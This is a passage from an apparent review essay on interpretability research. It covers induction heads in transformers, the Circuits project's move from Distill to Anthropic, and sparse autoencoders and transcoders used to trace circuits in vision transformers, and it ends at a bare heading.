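One of their diagrams was wrong. It was meant to show how strongly each head in the second layer reads from each head in the first, and it showed a single first-layer head supplying all the induction heads. To save time, the team had reordered the factors in a product of matrices before measuring its size. This preserves the product's nonzero eigenvalues but can change its size. The quantity they computed by mistake responded strongly to the connection they were looking for and filtered out the rest. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to several recent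 tokens. The corrected diagram still supports the mechanism they described, but it shows a less tidy model. An analysis of weights can still produce a misleadingly clean result, even though weights don't depend on anyone's choice of example pictures.

### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They suspected that these heads cause most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th.

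"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" redefined induction heads by their behavior, because they could not be read from the weights of models with MLP layers. Under the new definition, an induction head is any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes that token a more likely prediction. This made it possible to search for induction heads in every model, but the definition no longer showed how each head works.

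Induction heads appeared abruptly in every model with more than one layer, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the gap between the models' loss on the 50th token of the context and their lower loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. A gap of 0.4 nats corresponds to giving the right token about one and a half times the probability. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no jump.

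Timing alone is weak evidence, since other things could develop in the same window. The researchers therefore altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number the head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can look for a token by what came before it, which it normally can't do. One-layer models with the change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. The team also removed heads one at a time from the small models. In those without MLP layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

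Olsson and colleagues did not run these removals on the large models. For those models, they rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium and correlational. They suggested that other combinations of heads, which small models have no room for, might form at the same time and produce much of the in-context learning.

Some later results support that caution. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) examined attention heads in the language model GPT-J that matter when a prompt gives a few examples of a task. Several attend to the answers in the earlier examples, as an induction head would, but don't behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which covers models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, treats the two kinds of head as distinct but correlated mechanisms.

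The large models also contained heads that passed the random-token test and did more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the next word to translate in an English, French or German version of the same text. Another read invented text whose lines followed different patterns, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pattern. Olsson and colleagues selected these examples and could not explain mechanistically how either head works.

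Outside researchers confirmed the basic finding. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research group, replaced heads' attention in two-layer models with idealized patterns and measured how much of each head's contribution to performance remained. Strict attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the lower head's contribution. The simple induction rule preserved about 65% of the contribution of the upper, induction head. Also matching on the last two tokens raised that to about 75%, which left about a quarter unexplained even in models this small.

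### The MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their models partly because they had had "much less success" in understanding them, and they call this omission a major weakness of the work. In a standard transformer whose stream has d coordinates, an attention layer has four matrices of d² weights each. An MLP layer expands the stream to 4d neurons and compresses it again, which takes 8d² weights. The MLP layers therefore hold two thirds of the parameters in these layers, and the same is true in ViT-B/16. Without understanding the MLP layers, researchers could hope to understand less than the remaining third, because many heads use the MLP layers' output.

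Path expansion stops at the MLP layers because the GELU is not linear. Elhage and colleagues expected to need the approach from InceptionV1 here, which was to find out what each neuron represents, what activates it and what uses it. They thought the conditions were favourable because MLP neurons have a privileged basis and there are four times as many of them as coordinates in the residual stream. But they found most neurons hard to interpret. The exceptions were mainly neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

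In a note added in February 2023, Olah still described the MLP layers as the paper's biggest weakness and suspected that superposition was the cause. By then another group had reported that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, and Olah admitted feeling some relief that others were finding the same thing.

### What the transformer work inherited

The search for small algorithms carried over to transformers most completely. Olah and colleagues had borrowed the term "circuit motif" from biology for patterns that recur in a network's connections, and Elhage and colleagues said they aimed to find simple algorithmic patterns and motifs. The induction head is an algorithm in the same sense as the curve circuit, and it can be described even more briefly.

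Reading weights also carried over to transformers, but only to small models. Elhage and colleagues took from the InceptionV1 work the idea that weights need context to be meaningful, and provided that context by multiplying weights together until the result linked tokens to tokens. For models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues relied instead on behaviour, training curves and the effects of removing parts of the model. The meaning of "circuit" changed accordingly. In 2020 it meant features and the weights between them, but *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) defines it as the smallest part of a model that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task, with attention heads and whole MLP layers as its components. Researchers can find such a circuit by switching components on and off, without interpreting the weights.

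Researchers stopped using the single neuron as the unit of analysis, though more out of necessity than conviction. For attention layers, they turned to heads and paths. For MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues still thought that the clearest way forward would require individually interpretable neurons. Heads may not be the final unit either, since a 2025 update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported significant evidence of attention superposition, in which one attention feature is spread over several heads.

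The framework's main evidence is also no longer images. Instead of feature visualizations and photographs, it uses lists of tokens and passages of text with the attention drawn over them. This suits language models, whose inputs come from a fixed vocabulary. A ViT has a finite list of output classes but no such list of inputs, because two image patches are almost never identical. The tables that made one-layer language models readable therefore have no direct equivalent in vision. Although the method had been rebuilt for transformers in general, it needed more work before researchers could use it on images again.

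Two parts of the InceptionV1 project have little or no place in the transformer papers. One was the finding that neurons form coherent groups when a layer has several branches. A layer of attention heads is also a set of parallel branches, so the question still applies, but the framework addresses it only loosely, by describing what individual heads specialize in. The other was weight banding, the horizontal stripes that appear in the final-layer weights of common vision models. Stripes need weights arranged in spatial rows and columns, which a language model doesn't have. Researchers might still usefully study both topics in ViTs.

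The third was the census, the plan to go through a network neuron by neuron. The largest model that Olsson and colleagues studied has about 820,000 MLP neurons, 80 times as many as InceptionV1 has in total, and most neurons in language models are harder to interpret. The manual census ended with InceptionV1, but an automated version appeared in 2023, when GPT-4 generated explanations of the neurons in GPT-2.

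### Whether features and circuits recur

The expectation that features and circuits recur across models also survived, and it is the one that matters most when architectures change. Olah and colleagues wrote that if it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, along with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. But all four networks are CNNs and both features are simple ones from early layers, so these observations could not show whether anything would carry over to transformers. They also objected to earlier studies that had found matching neurons in different networks, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the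 same pictures while being different features. A proper test would need to find the same features in several models and then the same weights between those features. Olah's talk also mentioned a possible counterexample, which was that networks trained to play Atari games mostly did not seem to learn meaningful features.

Induction heads are better evidence that behaviour recurs. They appeared in every model with at least two layers that Olsson and colleagues trained, and Tom Lieberum found likely ones in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The circuit behind the behaviour is less constant. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has a second way of building an induction head. In the example above, a head in an earlier layer at position 6 would attend to the first "red" and copy its position, 2. The induction head would then attend to the next position, 3. The prediction is the same, but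 someone who looked for the first mechanism in the weights would not find it. A small design choice causes the difference. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, and the other models don't.

Components also change within a single model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that the conclusions of a circuit analysis tend to hold as a model trains further or grows, even though the particular attention heads involved change. Different tasks can share components, too. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, one about identifying a person in a sentence and the other about the colours of objects. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads, although the paper cautions that overlap is hard to measure. A change to the model based on the first circuit also raised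 accuracy on the second task from 49.6% to 93.7%, which would be unlikely if the overlap were superficial.

All these comparisons are between two language models or between two CNNs. The framework offers a link between the two architectures, because a convolution is a special case of attention. A 3 by 3 filter does the same job as nine heads that each attend to one fixed neighbouring position, and Elhage and colleagues cite work by Cordonnier and others that found many heads of roughly this kind in vision models. A ViT could therefore build a curve detector from lines in much the same way as InceptionV1. To show that it does, researchers would need to run the test that Olah and colleagues described in 2020, which is to identify the features in both networks and compare the weights that connect them.

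## Distill's hiatus and the move to language models

The Circuits team was well placed to compare the weights of InceptionV1 with those of a ViT. But its series of articles stopped in April 2021, and Distill, the journal that published it, went on hiatus in July. By December, Chris Olah was leading work on language transformers at another company. The dates and the participants' own explanations suggest that the rise of transformers was only loosely connected to the end of the project.

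### A small group with an open door

Olah and colleagues opened the thread on 10 March 2020. Distill planned to mix short articles with commentary from experts in neighbouring fields, and the editors intended to try two such threads before deciding whether the format was a good idea. Anyone could suggest an article in a public Slack channel, which in 2020 had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active.

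Some of this worked as planned. Distill invited two neuroscientists from Edinburgh to comment on one of the articles, according to *Three times Distill*, an issue of the machine learning newsletter Dynamically Typed. Ben Egan, a participant in the Slack channel, became a co-author of another. But a few people did most of the work. The thread's nine articles had nine authors in total. Michael Petrov co-wrote six of the articles, all with Olah, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Ludwig Schubert, according to ML Anthology, an index of papers.

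The thread's last article, *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021), appeared on 8 April 2021 and studied the horizontal stripes in the final-layer weights of common CNNs. When the researchers trained networks on images rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. Removing the averaging step at the end of the network eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, but not in VGG19. The researchers suspected that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that averaging would otherwise destroy. The study examined how a design choice affects what a network learns, and ViTs were about to raise the same kind of question on a larger scale.

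### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

Five weeks earlier, on 4 March, Distill had published a separate study of OpenAI's CLIP, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021). Seven of its eight authors came from the Circuits thread, and the eighth, Alec Radford, had developed CLIP.

CLIP has both convolutional and transformer versions. The team studied a convolutional one, a ResNet-50 scaled up fourfold. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Multimodal neurons*, reported that many of the classical techniques for CNNs applied directly. The team used feature visualization and looked at the photographs that most activated each neuron, and found most of the neurons easy to interpret.

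Some of the neurons responded to both pictures and text about the same subject, which was new. One responded to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels could fool the model in a similar way. The team also found a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, and suggested that developers could use these tools to find such associations before releasing a model.

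Studying single neurons had limits even in CLIP. The model could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that CLIP represents the city as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated way.

The study helps separate training from architecture as possible causes of the later trouble with ViTs. The CLIP model it examined was larger than InceptionV1 and learned from captions instead of class labels, yet the old tools still worked on it, so newer training methods alone did not make them fail. The comparison was not controlled, however, because the team did not run the same analysis on one of CLIP's vision transformers. Ghiasi and colleagues visualized those the following year and found neurons for similarly broad ideas once they targeted the MLP layers.

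CLIP's text model is a transformer, so the group was already dealing with attention. They replaced the attention in this model with a linear approximation to see which words would activate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues later cited this work as an early study of circuits that multiply two inputs, as attention heads do.

### Olah's reasons

Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, two months after the ViT paper. He then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic, a company focused on the safety of large models. The CLIP study and *Weight Banding* both came out after he left. Olah explained the move in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released in August 2021, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*.

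The argument was about safety. Olah thought companies would almost inevitably build larger and larger models, and that these would differ in kind from small ones. For example, some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. Researchers could not study this in smaller models, which struggled to produce coherent text at all. Olah estimated that safety researchers not closely involved in training the largest models would be working on systems one to three years out of date. Olah cited the CLIP study as one example of work that had needed access to a state-of-the-art model.

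This explanation would hold even if ViTs were easy to interpret. Olah had switched to language models "very recently" and saw no fundamental reason circuit analysis would fail on them. The team had already worked out a few simple circuits, which Olah said seemed "quite easy", although they had to extend the method to cover attention heads. Scale was the bigger worry, since the largest language models had millions of times as many parameters as the curve circuit, the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood.

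Dario Amodei, another of Anthropic's founders, describes the same order of events in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that the founders decided at the outset to make interpretability central to the company and to focus it on language models. They found their first mechanisms before they discovered that the vast majority of neurons were polysemantic, which held up progress for some time.

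Although founders have an incentive to present their choices as strategic, Olah's account does not read like an excuse for abandoning a problem that had proved too hard. He gave it before the team had published anything on transformers, and he was optimistic about both architectures.

### The hiatus notice

On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that the editors said they might extend indefinitely. Olah and Cammarata drafted the notice with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. The most immediate reason was burnout among the editors, who were volunteers with other jobs. They had spent 50 hours or more improving the diagrams and writing in some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article themselves.

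Helping authors also put Distill's editors in an awkward position, because an editor might spend weeks supporting an author and then have to reject the article. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered to make them co-authors, which was hard to reconcile with judging the work independently. Few people had both the research and design skills needed, so Distill's own editors wrote many of its articles. Some critics saw this as self-promotion, and Distill held back several of its editors' articles even though it considered them valuable.

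The editors had also come to doubt that a journal was needed. They had founded Distill on the theory that interactive articles would earn academic credit if they appeared in a real journal, but after four years they no longer believed this. Open-minded institutions seemed to take good work seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones were unmoved by the journal. The real obstacle was the effort that such articles take. Meanwhile, reviews had become slow, and the editors worried that Distill's existence was discouraging other people from starting something better. They now recommended self-publication for most articles.

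The editors did not mention transformers or give any reason related to architecture. They explicitly allowed existing threads to continue, so the hiatus did not close the Circuits thread, whose last article was already almost three months old. Starting a company may have left Olah with less time for volunteer editing, but this can only have been part of the cause, because the notice describes burnout among several volunteers over several years.

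### Where the authors went

The first article from Anthropic's team, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", appeared on 22 December 2021. It has 25 authors, of whom only Olah had also written for the Circuits thread. According to the article's statement of contributions, Olah developed the framework's foundational ideas, discovered induction heads, wrote the first draft and led the project. Elhage and colleagues thank Goh, Cammarata and Chelsea Voss, all from the original thread, for their support and comments.

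Most of the original group did not move to Anthropic with Olah. In March 2021 the CLIP paper listed Goh, Cammarata, Voss and Petrov at OpenAI and Shan Carter at Observable, a data visualization company. It listed no affiliation for Schubert or Olah. Carter later joined Anthropic. In January 2024, Carter, Olah and three others signed a note on the interpretability team's priorities in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, and the same five signed an Anthropic hiring notice that April.

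Cammarata also moved from vision to language models, but did so at OpenAI rather than Anthropic, as the second author of a 2023 project on explaining GPT-2's neurons. OpenAI's later work on circuits is also on language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) returns to the original aim of reading a network's weights, but with language models trained to have few nonzero weights. It presents one circuit, which closes a quoted string, in full detail. Two competing companies made the same change, which suggests that it did not depend only on Olah's choice of employer.

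### From a journal to a company's website

Anthropic's team published the framework on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team explains on the home page that it would previously have submitted such articles to Distill. It now publishes them itself, following the example of the researcher David Ha. Distill had praised Ha's self-published interactive articles in its hiatus notice.

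The new site kept several of Distill's practices. Its articles have interactive diagrams, and some include comments and replications by outside researchers. Corrections are added to the articles, as happened with the faulty diagram of connections between attention heads. Self-publication made it easier to share unfinished work. The short notes in the January 2024 update are meant to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and the update lists open problems for outsiders to work on.

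Distill's hiatus meant the loss of independent review and a neutral place to publish. Three anonymous reviewers had assessed the CLIP study, and Goh and colleagues published the reviews with it. Anthropic's team asks people to comment on drafts for the Transformer Circuits Thread, but it chooses what to publish, with no independent editor to accept or reject an article. Distill's editors had pointed out that authors from several institutions may prefer a venue that is not anyone's "home turf", and had suggested giving each article its own website instead. The Transformer Circuits Thread is a shared site that belongs to one company, and someone studying curve detectors in a ViT would have had no obvious reason to submit the results there. Distill's Circuits thread had invited outsiders to contribute articles on any neural network circuit, and much of its discussion took place in a channel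 that anyone could join.

### People or architecture

The study of image networks neuron by neuron and weight by weight stopped, but research on attribution maps continued without a break. Chefer and colleagues published their method for ViTs in the same month that Olah left OpenAI. About seven people had done most of the work on neurons and weights, so it was much more vulnerable to a change in their interests than attribution research was.

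The new architecture made this work harder. In InceptionV1, researchers could read a 5 by 5 grid of weights as a small picture. The framework implies that, ignoring normalization, two MLP neurons in successive blocks of ViT-B/16 have 13 weights between them. One applies within the same patch, and the other 12 each belong to an attention head. To interpret those 12, a researcher also has to know where each head attends, which can change with every input image.

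But language transformers have the same kind of weights, and researchers studied them anyway, so the difficulty of attention can't explain why they chose text over images. Text's fixed vocabulary may have made language more rewarding to study once they had started, but Olah and Amodei do not give it as a reason for starting.

Anthropic's team did try images again on a small scale, and in that case difficulty clearly influenced what they did next. The January 2024 update describes testing an early form of the sparse autoencoder approach on networks that classify handwritten digits. These networks had only one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons, and the team expected them to be easier than language models. The method found what looked like templates for different ways of drawing each digit, but the researchers could not tell whether the network used these features or they were just clusters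 of similar pictures. They eventually gave up and went straight to language models. Attention did not cause the difficulty, since the digit networks were neither CNNs nor transformers.

Priorities therefore seem to have mattered more than architecture. The researchers who knew the method best wanted to study the models they considered most dangerous, and they chose to do so before they knew how hard transformers would be. The change in architecture probably mainly affected other researchers, who could no longer simply reuse the methods from InceptionV1 to continue the work on ViTs. The original group could probably have made at least some progress if it had stayed with images, though it is impossible to know how much. Ghiasi and colleagues later succeeded with a modified version of feature visualization.

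## Sparse autoencoders: from language models back to vision

Anthropic's team gave up on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for handwritten digits, but the method worked better on language models, and in 2024 other researchers began applying it to images again. An SAE learns its own directions in a layer's activations, so the layer's individual units don't need to be meaningful. With SAEs, researchers could build circuits from features in a ViT, roughly as the circuits project had built them from neurons in InceptionV1. Critics dispute whether the directions are really the network's own features.

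### Superposition in two dimensions

A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network whose residual stream has two coordinates could represent fur, grass and wheels as three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

A picture that contains only fur puts the stream at (1, 0). A later layer can check for each feature by taking the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction. This gives 1 for fur and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. If the picture contains both fur and grass, the stream is at (0.5, 0.87) and the values after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the later layer can still detect both, but less clearly. If all three features are present, the directions cancel and the stream is at (0, 0), as if the picture were empty. Superposition therefore works well only when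 few features are present at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from one layer. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = ReLU(W₁x + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

where z lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is a reconstruction of x. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, and z is usually much longer than x. Training minimizes

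‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes using features, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with only a few features. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

In the example above, an ideal SAE would have three features and describe fur and grass together as z = (1, 1, 0). A single encoding step can't get every combination exactly right, so the reconstruction is approximate even here. Real dictionaries are far larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2,304 numbers per token.

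An SAE needs no privileged basis, because rotating the residual stream would only rotate the directions it has to find. It also needs no spatial map and no particular kind of layer. SAEs therefore ran unchanged on ViTs. Connecting the features into circuits was harder.

### Dictionaries and attribution graphs in language models

In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks use superposition when their features are sparse. The following year, two teams trained SAEs on small language models and found features for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terms. By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

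An SAE describes the state of a layer but not how the layer computed it. Transcoders, which Dunefsky and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, address this. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, whereas a transcoder imitates what an MLP layer does to its input:

W₂ · TopK(W₁x + c) + b ≈ MLP(x)

Transcoders get around the GELU, which had stopped Elhage and colleagues from multiplying weights through the MLP layers. A transcoder feature writes a fixed direction to the residual stream, and a feature in a later layer reads a fixed direction from it, so the direct connection between them is a virtual weight that does not depend on the input. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, prefer transcoders for this reason. They argue that researchers usually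 define connections between SAE features for particular inputs, which makes it hard to tell whether a pathway reflects the model's general behaviour.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the MLP layers of a language model with transcoders and drew attribution graphs. Each graph links the input tokens, active features and possible outputs for a single prompt, and shows how much each contributed to the next. Anthropic's researchers used these graphs to study how a model does arithmetic and reasons in several steps.

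### Back to InceptionV1

Polysemantic neurons had been a major obstacle to the original circuits project. In 2024, Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

The ten original curve-detecting neurons leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton tested the SAE features on the same kind of artificial curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. The network had already been representing curves at those orientations with combinations of neurons.

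The SAEs also split up neurons that had been hard to interpret. The circuits project could not categorize one neuron in the second layer, and the SAE divided its activity among features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes. Another neuron responded to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE found one feature for boundaries in general and another for the edges of fur.

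The most striking case was a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves facing left and curves facing right. The SAE split it into a left-curve feature and a right-curve feature, but also another double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that an SAE's features depend partly on a setting that the researcher chooses.

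Gorton presented the study as a very early report based on examples. To save computation, it covered only one of the parallel branches in each of the two deepest layers, on the assumption that each feature would stay within one branch. In a later appendix, Gorton trained an SAE on all the branches of a layer together and found that many features were spread across them, so the original SAEs must have missed some. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, with up to about 80% of their positive weight in one branch. In *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov extended the work to later layers and found that similar features tend to appear in branches with the same filter size.

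### 6,600 features in three vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (September 2025) is the closest thing to a ViT version of the circuits project. It trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT-B/16, DINOv2 and CLIP, and accepted only SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. The researchers labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all, and checked one another's labels. In a separate blind comparison, both the researchers and outside volunteers found the features easier to interpret than raw neurons.

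As in CNNs, features for colours and lines were common in the early layers, and features for objects and their parts were common in the later ones. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to label. Some responded to things people can recognize but rarely have a word for, like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

The early features also showed the effects of cutting a picture into patches. One feature in the first layer detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fitted inside a single patch. A CNN largely avoids this problem because its filters slide over the picture. Other features responded to a particular row, column or patch regardless of what was there. Together, these position detectors covered the whole grid, and they probably come from the ViT's position embeddings.

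The researchers also found curve detectors. To test them, they repeated the 2020 tuning-curve experiment, drawing artificial curves at different angles and curvatures. Each curve detector in the ViT's second layer responded to a particular angle, and together they covered all 360 degrees.

The ViT's second-layer features detect curves, as some InceptionV1 features do, but the curves must be much tighter. Each artificial curve fitted inside one patch, which is only 16 pixels wide. InceptionV1's curve detectors prefer a radius of about 60 pixels, and a curve of that radius departs from a straight line by only about half a pixel across 16 pixels.

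### Building circuits from the features

The team next connected features in neighbouring layers. They estimated the importance of a connection from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the score for the class, relative to the average class, and u′ is the feature's median activation across the dataset. Suppose u has an activation of 5 on this picture and a median of 0. If each unit of u raises d by 0.4, and each unit of d raises the class score by 0.5, the connection contributes 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 to the score. The researchers picked the most important features in the last layer, then the features most strongly connected to those in the layer before, and so on back to the first.

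Finding circuits was harder in ViT-B/16 than in language models because it uses 197 tokens per picture, while studies of language-model circuits mostly use short prompts, and because any token can influence any other through attention. A single pair of features therefore has 197 × 197, or 38,809, possible connections. The team averaged each feature over all tokens, which left one connection per pair and made the calculation about 200 times faster, reducing it to a few seconds per picture.

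The other obstacle was noise in the gradients that the formula relies on. The researchers extended LibraGrad, the gradient correction for attention and normalization layers, to cover features inside the network. They also had to treat the SAE's own normalization as a constant.

Faithfulness here is the percentage of the class score that remains after setting every feature outside the circuit to its median value. At 100%, the circuit alone gives the full score. The table shows averages over 1,500 ImageNet pictures and a range of circuit sizes.

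| Circuit made of | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons, ordinary gradients | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| SAE features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| SAE features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

On the supervised ViT, SAE features reached 94.1% and neurons 61.4%. The neurons appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the comparison doesn't show how SAE features would do against MLP neurons. The 94.1% is also an average over circuits of many sizes, including very large ones, so it doesn't mean that the paper's diagrams, which show three features per layer, account for 94% of a decision.

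The researchers also tested the circuits' connections. When they switched off a circuit's features in one layer, the activations of its features in later layers fell by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The connections reflect real influence, but the gap between these circuits and random ones is much smaller here than it was for faithfulness.

One diagram traces how the supervised ViT recognizes a Granny Smith apple. Features for the colour green dominate up to the sixth layer, then features for round shapes appear, and then features for round fruits. A feature specific to Granny Smith apples appears one layer before the end of the diagram. Another diagram traces a feature for the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts feed into line detectors, which feed into a curve detector, and the line and curve detectors together feed into the final feature. InceptionV1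 builds its curve detectors in much the same order.

This partly answers the question of whether circuits recur across architectures. The researchers found similar features in a ViT, with similar connections between them. But they measured the connections with gradients on individual pictures, whereas the InceptionV1 study used weights, which are the same for every picture. They also judged the similarity by eye. Showing that the two networks use the same algorithm would take a closer comparison.

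The best evidence that the features are useful is an experiment on misleading cues. ImageNet pictures of freight cars often include graffiti, and the circuit for one such picture contained a graffiti feature alongside features for containers and wheels. For each of seven classes with a misleading cue like this, the researchers found the misleading feature in the circuit for a single picture and switched it off. They measured how well the class score separated pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. A method that analyses every training picture in a class reached an AUC of 0.917.

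### What averaging over tokens loses

A circuit averaged over tokens shows that graffiti and wheels both contributed to "freight car", but not whether the graffiti was on the train or on a wall behind it. It also doesn't show when the class token collected the information, or from which patches. The researchers argue that many of the lost connections would be redundant because neighbouring patches often contain the same features. They acknowledge that others may matter, particularly those involving the class token.

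Their circuits also skip over the attention and MLP layers. Gradients pass through both, so a connection includes their combined effect but doesn't show which attention head moved the information. This would have been a large gap for the original circuits project, which aimed to explain how each step works. Skipping these layers does keep the diagrams small enough for a person to read.

Ding and colleagues accepted the same trade-off in October 2026, when they used transcoders to study how CLIP and DINO represent abstract ideas. Their circuits suggest that a model recognizes an icon for "angry" partly through concrete features such as fire or an upset face. Switching off these features affected recognition of the abstract idea, which supports this account. For icons with written words, the model used text features instead.

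The labels in these circuits are less reliable. A language model first listed the things visible in each icon, and a feature could receive only labels from that list. A feature that responds to both red and circles is therefore labeled "red" whenever the icon has no circle. This makes each diagram easier to read but hides that the feature is polysemantic. The transcoders also kept 1,024 features active at a time, which is hard to call sparse when a ViT-B/16 token has only 768 numbers.

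### Replacing CLIP's MLP layers

If transcoders imitate MLP layers well enough, a network should still work when they take over. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested this on two CLIP vision transformers in April 2026. They used cross-layer transcoders, the kind behind Anthropic's attribution graphs, which predict the output of MLP layer j from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

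ŷⱼ = Σᵢ≤ⱼ Wᵢⱼ zᵢ

Each layer had 12,288 features, and in the version described here at most 128 were active for any token. The attention layers were unchanged.

The reconstructions were good on average, explaining about 90% to 95% of the variance. On ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the first and last layers were the easiest to reconstruct, at 96% or more. The figure fell to about 86% between the eighth and tenth of the 12 layers.

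The researchers then put the transcoders into the network and measured its accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| MLP layers replaced | ViT-B/32, class token only | ViT-B/32, all tokens | ViT-B/16, class token only | ViT-B/16, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Last 2 | 80.7% | 80.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Last 5 | 80.7% | 80.4% | 84.2% | 84.3% |
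| Last 9 | 80.8% | 75.4% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| All 12 | 80.9% | 68.9% | 84.0% | 80.9% |

Replacing the early layers with transcoders hurt the network's performance, even though the first layer is among the easiest to reconstruct. Replacing the last five layers had almost no effect, although these include the ones with the worst reconstructions. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor predictor of whether a replacement works. An error in an early layer passes through every later block and can grow along the way. The transcoders were also trained on the original network's activations, not on inputs distorted by earlier transcoders.

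Replacing the MLP layers for the class token alone did no harm at any depth, but this is an easy test because the patch tokens still pass through the original layers, and attention can carry the necessary information from them to the class token. Ghiasi and colleagues had found that a ViT loses only about six points of accuracy when the class token is left out of the first 11 blocks.

Ordinary transcoders, which use only one layer's features, did about as well as cross-layer ones, reaching 70.1% on ViT-B/32 when they replaced everything. Cross-layer transcoders have the advantage of showing which earlier layers contributed to a later result. For the last MLP layer of ViT-B/32, removing the highest-scoring layer's contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers' contributions left it at 80.6%. On the COCO dataset, removing the top layer's contribution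 lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

None of this explains the attention layers, which still decide what information moves between patches. Chatzoudis and colleagues leave them to future work.

### Random baselines

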